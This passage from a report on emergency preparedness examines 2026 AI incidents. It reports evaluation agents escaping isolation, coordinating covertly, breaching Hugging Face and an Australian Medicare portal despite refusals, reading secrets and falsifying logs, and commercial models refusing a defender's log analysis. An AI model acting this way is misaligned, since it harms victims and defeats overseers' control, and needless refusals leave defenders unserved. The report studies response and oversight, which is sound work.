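| Effectiveness of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Communication within their organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.49 |
| Communication with other organisations | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.41 |
| Main role was clear | 92% | 90% | 0.79 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Skryabina and colleagues made 18 comparisons of this kind, and only the first in the table shows a clear difference. One result in 18 can easily stand out by luck, so a standard correction multiplies the p-value by 18. This raises it from 0.001 to only 0.018, so staff who had taken part in an exercise probably did feel better prepared.

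Hospital staff rated their performance almost equally whether or not they had taken part in the exercises. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, since the data are compatible with participants rating their own response anywhere from about 0.2 points lower to nearly 0.5 points higher than non-participants. The two groups also worked side by side, and one interviewee recalled colleagues who had skipped the exercises saying they were glad to have had someone there who knew what to do. If the exercises helped whole hospitals, comparing individuals within those hospitals would miss much of the benefit.

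Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders provide better evidence of a benefit, because they describe specific changes. Staff had fixed some basic problems that the exercises exposed, so they could concentrate on getting blood to patients. One interviewee kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, having learned in the exercise that this saves lives. Another said that health leaders used the new distribution plan that night only because Socrates had given them confidence in it. The plan meant that ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. In these cases, people acted on the results of an exercise within two months, and this seems to have helped in a real emergency.

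Hindsight may have influenced these accounts. The interviews took place between October and December, when everyone knew how the night had gone, and someone who has spent a day preparing for a bombing will naturally credit the preparation. The study doesn't compare waiting times or deaths with those at hospitals that hadn't held exercises. Three of the five authors worked for the department that delivered the exercises, though they weren't on the delivery teams. The paper describes its findings as "strong objective evidence" of a better response, which is too strong for a study that relies on participants' accounts.

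Conditions were also unusually favourable. Staff had rehearsed a suicide bombing in the same city less than eight weeks before the real attack, and several thought the recent practice was important. One wasn't sure the training would have worked as well six months later. An AI company that rehearses the theft of a model and faces a misbehaving agent two years later should expect a smaller benefit.

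The evidence is weakest for tabletop exercises, the format of most published AI exercises. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their ability to respond. Only 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise, said the same about it. The numbers are small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose work on the night was different. Still, moving simulated patients through a real hospital plausibly teaches more than discussing how to do it.

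Even if exercises clearly helped the hospitals, that wouldn't show that the emergency services as a whole were ready, because firefighters took more than two hours to reach the Arena.

### What other studies measure

Researchers often sort the effects of training into four levels devised by Donald Kirkpatrick. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* defines them as reaction (whether participants liked the training or felt more confident), learning (what they know or can do afterwards), behaviour at work, and impact on the organisation. Only the last two concern what happens after people return to their jobs.

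*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 13 studies from nine countries. It added a category for performance during the exercise, such as how accurately participants sorted casualties by urgency.

| What the studies measured | Studies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Reaction | 10 |
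| Learning | 10 |
| Performance within the exercise | 8 |
| Later behaviour at work | 2 |
| Effects on the organisation | 3 |

Most studies measured several of these, so the numbers add up to more than 13. Only three studies account for the last two rows. One is the Manchester study, and another followed a Swedish course for 16 doctors, some of whom later became preparedness coordinators or began training as instructors. The third tracked for two years how prepared American hospitals were for disasters involving children. The Manchester study is therefore the only one of the 13 in which participants went on to face a real emergency.

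Even that study provides little evidence about tabletop exercises. Prashanth and colleagues describe its scenario as a suicide bombing and gun attack, but that was the scenario for Socrates, which wasn't a tabletop exercise. Just five people in the survey had attended only the tabletop exercise.

Randomised trials are rare, and the three described here do not test whether an organisation responds better to an emergency. The only one that Prashanth and colleagues found tested the knowledge of 83 Thai paramedic students and retested it a week later. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) includes two others among its 29 papers. In one, 60 nurses in India took multiple-choice tests. The other followed 480 people in Haiti for seven months after a three-day community training programme. These trials do show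 that researchers can assign disaster training at random.

Mahdi and colleagues found no evidence of a long-term benefit to public health preparedness, yet they write in their abstract that there is "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool for improving the response to disasters. The evidence they review doesn't justify that certainty, but a lack of evidence about long-term effects doesn't show that there are none.

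Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, likewise describe research on how exercises affect the response to real emergencies as underdeveloped. Their review is about how to design good exercises, and 10 of its 15 studies evaluate a single exercise. Only two of the 15 gave enough information to meet every item on the reviewers' quality checklist.

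Independent evidence seems even scarcer for cyber incidents. Companies that sell security products or help with breaches report lower average losses among organisations that test their response plans. These companies have an interest in the result. Well-run organisations are also probably more likely both to test their plans and to patch their software, so a comparison of average losses can't separate the effect of testing from that of good management.

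### How Britain rehearsed for a pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists 13 key exercises that Britain held between 2003 and 2018 to prepare for outbreaks of disease. Six were about pandemic influenza and five about SARS or MERS, which, like Covid-19, are caused by coronaviruses. Officials rehearsed large outbreaks of influenza and small outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases, but none of the exercises tested a new infectious disease on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic.

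This gap affected preparations. Public Health England, the agency responsible for developing tests for new diseases, planned for at most a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection. It had no plan for mass testing or mass contact tracing. No exercise in any of the four nations tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

Cygnus, held in October 2016, was the largest of the recent exercises. Over three days, more than 950 people from central government, the devolved nations, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so participants could not try to stop the virus early.

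The exercise still produced useful findings. The report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle deaths couldn't expand enough. Hospitals planned to move patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to take them. Organisations had also planned separately and often relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of their plans.

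What happened next is well documented:

- In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the threat of pandemic influenza. They agreed to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion.
- In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan covered hospitals, social care, deaths, staff absence and draft legislation, but left out all three of the ministers' ideas.
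- In August the head of the government's civil emergencies unit warned that the programme lacked resources.
- In April 2018 two ministers reported that the board had achieved a lot but had more to do. The work was now running a year late.
- From November 2018 to November 2019 the board didn't meet. Its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. The ministers' committee never met again after February 2017.

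Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to learn about the exercise and the board. He believed the work was being done because there was a structure with resources to do it.

Counting how many of the 22 lessons officials completed would understate the problem, because the three ideas missing from the board's work plan were among the most relevant to Covid-19. Still, the government drew on the board's draft legislation when it wrote the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

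### Two different failures

People often summarise this history by saying that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the former chief medical officer Sally Davies regretted the reliance on an influenza plan. But the wrong choice of scenario explains only some of what was missing in January 2020:

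| What Britain needed | Had anything pointed to the need? | Situation when the pandemic began |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity in hospitals and social care | Yes, Cygnus | On the board's work plan, which was running late |
| A system for mass quarantine | Yes, outbreaks of and exercises on MERS and Ebola | The health department had put the work on hold |
| Health measures at ports | Yes, the response to Ebola and a review in 2017 | Officials agreed a programme in November 2019 but hadn't completed it |
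| Mass testing and contact tracing | Not tested in any exercise | Officials had to build them from scratch |

Testing and tracing is the clearest case of rehearsing the wrong hazard. Officials could still have worked out the need for it by imagining a disease like MERS spreading on the scale of an influenza pandemic, but the Inquiry found that they rarely asked such "what if" questions. In the first three rows, they had learned about the problem in time but didn't finish the work, and even a well-chosen scenario doesn't help in such cases.

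The two failures multiply. Suppose an institution's exercises reveal 60% of the abilities it will need but lacks, and it builds 20% of those revealed. It will then have only 12% (0.6 × 0.2) of the missing abilities when the emergency comes. Choosing perfect scenarios would raise this to 20%, while keeping the same scenarios and building 60% of what they reveal would raise it to 36%. An institution that already fixes nearly everything it finds would gain more from better scenarios. These numbers are invented, but the British record looks much more like the first institution's.

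Poor communication made follow-up harder. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency groups took part in Cygnus. The association that represents local councils obtained the Cygnus report in 2020 through another organisation's legal action. It didn't learn of Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on MERS, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

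The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". This problem also occurs outside Britain. In *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 health managers in Iran who had run exercises. Their complaints included leaders who treated drills as a performance, a lack of corrective action plans, and frequent changes of management. These interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they make it unlikely that the British failure was due only to chance or to one committee.

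### When failing a scenario has consequences

In early 2009, US regulators tested whether the country's 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession. In the harsher of two scenarios, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. In May the regulators announced that 10 of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. These ten banks had a month to produce a plan and six months to raise the capital. The US Treasury would provide what they couldn't get from investors, but only one of the ten needed that help.

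The scenario wasn't especially accurate. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, which was higher than in the harsher scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, which was lower. These errors hardly mattered, because extra capital absorbs losses whatever causes them. The banks had to act on a shortfall within months, whereas Britain's ministers could stop meeting without penalty.

It is tempting to conclude that binding follow-up matters more than the scenario, but the two cases differ in other ways too:

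- A regulator can express a bank's shortfall in dollars and check whether the bank has raised them. There is no comparable number for a country's ability to run social care in a pandemic.
- Regulators already had legal power over the banks, while the British government was mostly asking itself to act.
- The financial crisis was already under way, so nobody needed persuading that it could happen.
- The Treasury's money made it credible that the banks would have the capital by the deadline.

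A 2010 European test of 91 banks also shows that consequences for failing aren't enough when the scenario is too mild, because institutions pass and have nothing to follow up. Banks that failed were supposed to raise capital, but only seven failed. Both Irish banks in the test passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

These cases suggest that a scenario has to be severe enough to expose the main weaknesses, but that making it more accurate adds little if nobody has to act on the findings. Britain's exercises exposed the main weaknesses in hospital capacity and quarantine, so better follow-up would have helped more in those areas than another scenario. Officials first needed a different scenario to expose the weaknesses in mass testing.

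Consequences can also make participants less candid. An AI company can stay quiet about its weaknesses, as some Californian utilities apparently did about theirs, whereas a bank can't easily hide its loans from a regulator. FEMA has good reason to make tabletop exercises no-fault, so it would be better to keep the discussion no-fault and attach consequences to a separate test with a measurable result. For instance, a regulator could require a company to show that it can stop all its agents within ten minutes. A company that failed would have to restrict the agents' access until it passed. The regulator would need the legal power to require both.

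The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has proposed a weaker measure. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* calls on Britain's four governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and then an action plan, for which Civil Service World gives a deadline of six months. The UK government also says it will use a dashboard to track the commitments it made in response to the Inquiry's second report. Publication would have helped the councils that never saw the findings, and it lets journalists notice when a government hasn't acted, but it doesn't ensure that the government funds its plan.

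### Costs and harms

Small exercises take little staff time. Twenty officials in a two-hour tabletop exercise spend 40 hours between them, plus the organisers' time. Larger programmes take much more. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 270-minute programme for 90 Chinese nurses, or 405 hours of their time in total. If all 950 participants in Cygnus attended for three days, they spent 2,850 working days on it.

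It might be worth spending ten times as much if an exercise prevented even a few deaths. Staff time is a more serious constraint than money, because exercises often need the same specialists who would have to fix the problems. Britain found 950 people for a three-day exercise, but the board responsible for acting on the results was short of resources within months. An institution with a backlog of unfixed problems should probably cancel its next exercise and use the time to fix them.

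Exercises can also make people more confident without making them more capable. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 American doctors in training attended a two-hour session. Afterwards they were significantly more confident in managing a disaster, but their scores on a knowledge test hadn't changed significantly. Only about 13 or 14 people answered each survey, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. In the Manchester survey, people who had taken part in exercises also felt better prepared but didn't rate their performance higher.

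A nurse who feels prepared may panic less, and several Manchester interviewees said that confidence helped them act. But confidence becomes dangerous when it replaces a precaution, for instance if a company gives an AI agent access to its payment system because the security team handled a simulated escape well. Leaders who weren't at the exercise can also become overconfident. Hancock was reassured that a programme existed, shortly before its board stopped meeting for a year.

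A third harm is fixation on one storyline. Participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of swine flu, and officials who have practised only disconnecting an AI agent may similarly disconnect one that patients depend on. *Exploring the relationship between shared identity and interoperability* cites advice to vary the circumstances within an exercise and between scenarios, which should reduce this risk. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often fixation happens or how much variation prevents it.

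### A trial that could answer the question

A good trial would randomly assign whole agencies rather than individual staff, because exercises are supposed to improve organisations and trained staff help their untrained colleagues. One group would rehearse a single named scenario, such as Robot Insurgency, several times. A second would spend the same number of hours on a varied set of scenarios, and a third would do no exercises. Six months later, every agency would face an unannounced simulated incident that none of them had seen, chosen by people outside the training team.

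Assessors who don't know which group an agency belongs to would record three times:

1. How long the agency takes to notify everyone who needs to know.
2. How long it takes to make the main decision, such as shutting a system down.
3. How long it takes to contain the incident.

Measurements of response time should start when the first evidence becomes available, even if nobody notices it. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents misbehaved for three days before an alert led staff to stop them, which then took less than an hour. Measuring only from the alert would have made the institute look very well prepared.

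Assessors should record the harm a response causes as well as its speed, because a team could score best on speed alone by switching everything off at the first alarm. The test should include false alarms, and incidents both similar to and different from the named scenario. If agencies that rehearsed the named scenario did better than the untrained group on similar incidents but worse on different ones, this would be good evidence of fixation. Researchers could measure false confidence by asking each team beforehand how long it expects to take, then comparing that with the actual time. If trained teams predicted two hours and took four, while untrained teams predicted five and took four and a half, the exercises would have made the trained teams slightly faster but much too optimistic.

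Exercises can be measured in a standard way. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* describes two full-scale aircraft disaster exercises, held in 2008 and 2010 with the same set-up. Trained evaluators recorded how well the responders performed and what would have happened to the patients. The ambulance and rescue command at the scene scored 3 points in the first exercise and 15 in the second. Two exercises are too few to show why the score rose, but the evaluators collected all the data they wanted.

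The main difficulty is finding enough agencies. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups is

agencies per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If containment times vary across agencies with a standard deviation of two and a half hours, detecting a one-hour improvement takes 100 agencies per group, or 300 in all. Detecting a two-hour improvement takes 25 per group, or 75 in all. Also testing every agency before the training would reduce the number of agencies needed, but it would give the untrained group a rehearsal.

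There are enough hospitals, water companies or local councils in a country for such a trial, but too few national governments or frontier AI companies. An AI company could randomise its on-call teams, but they would share managers and talk to each other, so the trial would probably underestimate the benefit. A result from 300 water companies would also be weak evidence of whether a president's advisers make better decisions after a two-hour game.

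The trial could also test follow-up. Half of the agencies in each exercise group, chosen at random, would receive money and a deadline to fix the problems they found, while the others would receive only a report. This would give much stronger evidence than the comparison between banks and pandemics about whether follow-up matters more than the choice of scenario. The researchers would need more agencies to tell whether the effect of follow-up depends on the scenario.

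An unannounced test can be dangerous, because staff who believe it is real may cancel operations or call the police. A few senior people should know about it and be able to stop it at once. In a test of an AI incident, the misbehaving agent should have access only to copies of the agency's systems.

Even then, the trial would measure the response to a simulated emergency, so the researchers should also record how the same agencies later handle real incidents. Researchers already do something similar in fields where emergencies are common. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* reviews 16 studies of simulation training in intensive care for children and newborns, with outcomes that include how quickly teams respond and how many patients die. Serious AI incidents are much rarer at any one agency, but software failures, stolen passwords and AI agents that exceed their instructions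 happen often enough to measure. Records of these incidents would show whether faster notification in a test carries over to routine incidents, but not whether it would carry over to a catastrophe.

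## How institutions responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for a way to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other used an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

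Incidents like this are unplanned tests of readiness. Responders have to recognize the crisis without a facilitator's prompt and manage with whatever authority, contacts and software they have that day.

Two other cases have useful public records. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government website that held statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

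| Incident | Happened | Developer discovered its role | Developer told the victim | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July | By 31 July |

The time from discovery to notification ranged from less than a day to more than four weeks. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Anthropic contacted its three victims after a weekend. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, so its speed with Hugging Face didn't reflect a general ability to notify victims quickly.

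One disclosure also led to others. Anthropic began checking its test records two days after OpenAI went public, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and found all three breaches a day later. Evidence of the earliest breach had been available for 12 to 16 weeks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review started after the Hugging Face attack. This is a good reason to tell other developers, as well as the victims, about an incident. Developers can't rely on victims to report breaches, since two of Anthropic's three hadn't noticed anything, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

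### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes several earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a software repository as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

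On 5 July, after the repository crashed, responders discovered that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

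The responders of 27 June correctly identified the source of the problem two weeks before the break-in, but they seem to have had no rule for stopping when agents coordinated without permission. Suppose pausing an evaluation for a day costs $50,000 and a breach costs $10 million. If a pause would prevent the breach, it is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of leading to one. Nobody can reliably judge such small chances while on call, so it makes sense to decide beforehand which alerts require a pause.

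But a rule that covers every alert would be too expensive. If only one alert in 1,000 leads to a breach, pausing for all 1,000 costs $50 million to prevent a $10 million loss. The rule should apply only to behaviour that is rare and worrying, such as agents in separate runs sharing stolen passwords.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised the alert that eventually led OpenAI to the source of the activity, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The UK AI Security Institute had stopped its own misbehaving agents within an hour of an alert, but OpenAI's alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff only later connected it with the evaluation.

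Shutting down the models took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version. A stand-down drill should therefore start with an inventory of saved model versions, so that staff don't overlook any.

Almost all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. METR's three investigators (two employees and a contractor from the research organisation Redwood) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read the agents' messages and reasoning. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records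 it reviewed date from 7 July or later. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but only weak evidence of why people didn't stop them earlier, which matters more for readiness.

The investigators still used their access to correct an early explanation. OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement of 21 July that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Responders may therefore protect the wrong files if they protect only those they expect an agent to seek.

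### What Hugging Face learned during the attack

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Despite these forecasts, the company met an obstacle it hadn't expected.

The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to analyse it, because doing this by hand would have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords in-house. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it.

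A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this problem, because a player could say "We'll have a model go through the logs" and nobody would check whether that worked. Finding the problem requires sending real attack commands to the model, which takes ten minutes and doesn't require a scenario. Developers can also help by approving security teams for less restricted access in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access only after the attack.

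Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or gave them a high enough priority, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze. OpenAI staff likewise saw the agents' behaviour but underestimated it, so buying more sensors wouldn't have solved either company's problem.

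It is unclear when Hugging Face detected the attack. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents last acted on Monday 13 July, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July.

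Weekend coverage matters because agents keep running through weekends. In noze's figures, 11,569 of about 17,600 recorded actions, or 66%, took place on that Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Other responses also spanned weekends. Anthropic found its breaches on a Friday and told the victims on Monday. Australian officials first read OpenAI's warning on a Friday afternoon and began checking it on Monday. Exercises that always start early in the week won't reveal weaknesses in weekend response.

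### From the Medicare breach to the announcement

The Medicare case has the most detailed public record of a government's response, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. In Australian time, the steps were as follows:

| Step | Dates | Days | What might have shortened it |
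|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 19 June – 12 August | 54 | Monitoring of agents while they run |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August – 10 September | 29 | A deadline for notifying victims |
| Staff read the email | 10–11 September | 1 | A contact point with staff on duty |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11–15 September | 4 | Weekend cover, or closing the portal first |
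| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 15–19 September | 4 | A rule for reporting intrusions by AI agents |
| The government announces it | 19–24 September | 5 | A deadline for publication |

People usually give the delay before OpenAI's email as 84 days, counting from the US date of 18 June to the Australian date of 10 September. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days.

Discovery took 54 of the 83 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. A duty to notify victims can only start once a company knows there is a victim, so requiring OpenAI to send its email within three days of discovery would have cut the total to 57 days. Shortening the first 54 days would have required monitoring the agent as it worked, or better detection by the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health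 portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

The 29-day delay is harder to defend. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It was reviewing billions of test and training runs, so it couldn't investigate each case immediately. But it could have sent a short warning that one of its agents might have entered the portal, and followed up with details later. The flaw stayed open for 88 days, including 34 after OpenAI had recorded the incident, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

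OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The mailbox also received hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw five days after it was sent. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5:26 p.m. on 15 September and took the portal offline 34 minutes later. A call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was then arranged for five days later.

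Services Australia classified the incident as "low" impact. That was reasonable as far as the data was concerned, since nobody has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. But the classification was based only on the damage, and ministers cared at least as much that a company's AI agent had ignored repeated refusals and broken into a government system. A second question on the form, asking whether an AI system had acted without instructions, would have alerted them to this sooner.

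Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but Services Australia hadn't contacted it by Saturday 19 September, when a member of the minister's office asked about it. The agency's head of information security replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem and could contact the institute the following week. His priorities were sensible, but the institute might have helped to judge what the agent was likely to have done, and telling it would have taken one email if it had been on a contact list.

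An earlier audit, described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, found that Services Australia had processed only 27% of confirmed privacy breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. This is weak evidence about the mailbox, because privacy breaches and warnings about software flaws go through different procedures. But the agency's recorded privacy incidents had tripled in four years, to 11,413, so it was probably short of people to sort urgent reports from routine ones.

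The breach led to a taskforce under the Prime Minister's department, a rapid review of how agencies respond to AI-related cyber incidents, and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better protected government site. The findings are meant to inform AI safety legislation that the government plans for 2027. Until that legislation passes, companies will largely decide for themselves whether to give notice of an incident.

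OpenAI published its own rules for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September. It intends to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but telling the affected organisation privately wouldn't, so the rules should set a fixed deadline for doing that.

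### Reporting duties that wait for harm

Existing laws might not have covered the Medicare breach even if they had applied in Australia. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that the main triggers for reporting in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in most cases require harm to have occurred.

Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The thief may have made many copies before anyone can establish that, and the developer may never learn about the harm because it happens on other people's systems. Gomez and colleagues find only one trigger in either law that clearly works without confirmed harm, which is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to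 get around its controls. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own records, so this provision could apply, depending on how regulators treat behaviour during tests.

Thresholds can also be too high or too vague. SB 53 uses clear figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage, but a breach that harms 10,000 people less severely falls below them. The EU law includes violations of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a developer would first have to list those obligations and then work out how a violation would appear in its data.

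Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial companies. Those rules set several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients or disruption lasting over 24 hours, and require companies to combine incidents with the same root cause. This would be a clear improvement for AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that entered the Medicare portal all broke into outside systems while working on OpenAI's internal tests, so OpenAI could have reported them as one problem.

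### How the escalation criteria did in a stress test

Gomez and colleagues also propose their own criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause, then judges the type and severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders and whether it is permanent. The last criterion covers near misses that expose a weakness elsewhere. The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international response needed).

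They tested the criteria on paper with ten incidents, asking when each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They then varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

The results were less convincing for harm that builds up. At its peak, one chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image may score only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but the researchers say the incident reached the required 4 once they assessed the images together. They also say it never reached 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. The escalation therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement,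 and others might have decided differently. Ten prominent cases also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would cause among thousands of minor incidents.

One discarded case involved a credible warning that nobody passed on. Excluding it may be right for an international system, but criteria used inside a company need to include such cases, as the alert of 27 June shows.

The Medicare breach is a useful eleventh case. If an agent that ignores repeated blocks counts as a loss of developer control, the criteria require immediate escalation. If it doesn't, the breach's severity is too low for escalation, but the criteria still call for an alert because the breach affected another country and revealed a weakness that other agents might exploit. Either way, other governments would have heard about it. Since the response depends on what "loss of control" means, an institution should define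 the term before an incident.

Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance for problems without a clear beginning and reacting when the rate exceeds it, as banks do with fraud. Suppose agents normally try to get around a block in 2 of every 10,000 runs, and the company sets its tolerance at 5. A week with a rate of 12 would trigger a review, even if no single attempt seemed serious. This could have helped at OpenAI, where a later review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models behind the attack.

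### Who decides, and what they may do

A year before the Hugging Face attack, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warned in their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, that governments consider making reports mandatory, and that containment measures be fast and flexible. OpenAI's on-call staff still faced unclear thresholds 11 months later, so the published warning evidently wasn't enough to fix the problem.

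OpenAI is adding severity levels to its existing AI safety incident response plan for behaviour such as getting around restrictions or coordinating between runs, each with a required response. The plan will also specify which teams take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart. These changes address the failures of June and July quite directly. But the company sets the criteria for each level, judges whether they are met and bears the cost of any pause, so outsiders need some way to check that it follows the plan.

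Somani et al. and OpenAI mostly divide responsibilities within one organisation or assign general tasks to governments. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) focuses on coordination between organisations. It proposes that a public authority run a registry with a shared library of scenarios. For each scenario, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps.

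If the registry had a scenario called "An AI agent enters a government website", OpenAI might file a plan to email the affected agency. Services Australia might file a plan to check its public mailbox once a day and to inform the Australian Signals Directorate after confirming a flaw. Anyone who read the two plans together could see, without running an exercise, that a warning sent on a Friday evening might not reach the directorate until the following week. The plans are only comparable if everyone responds to the same scenario, which gives a fixed storyline a clear practical use.

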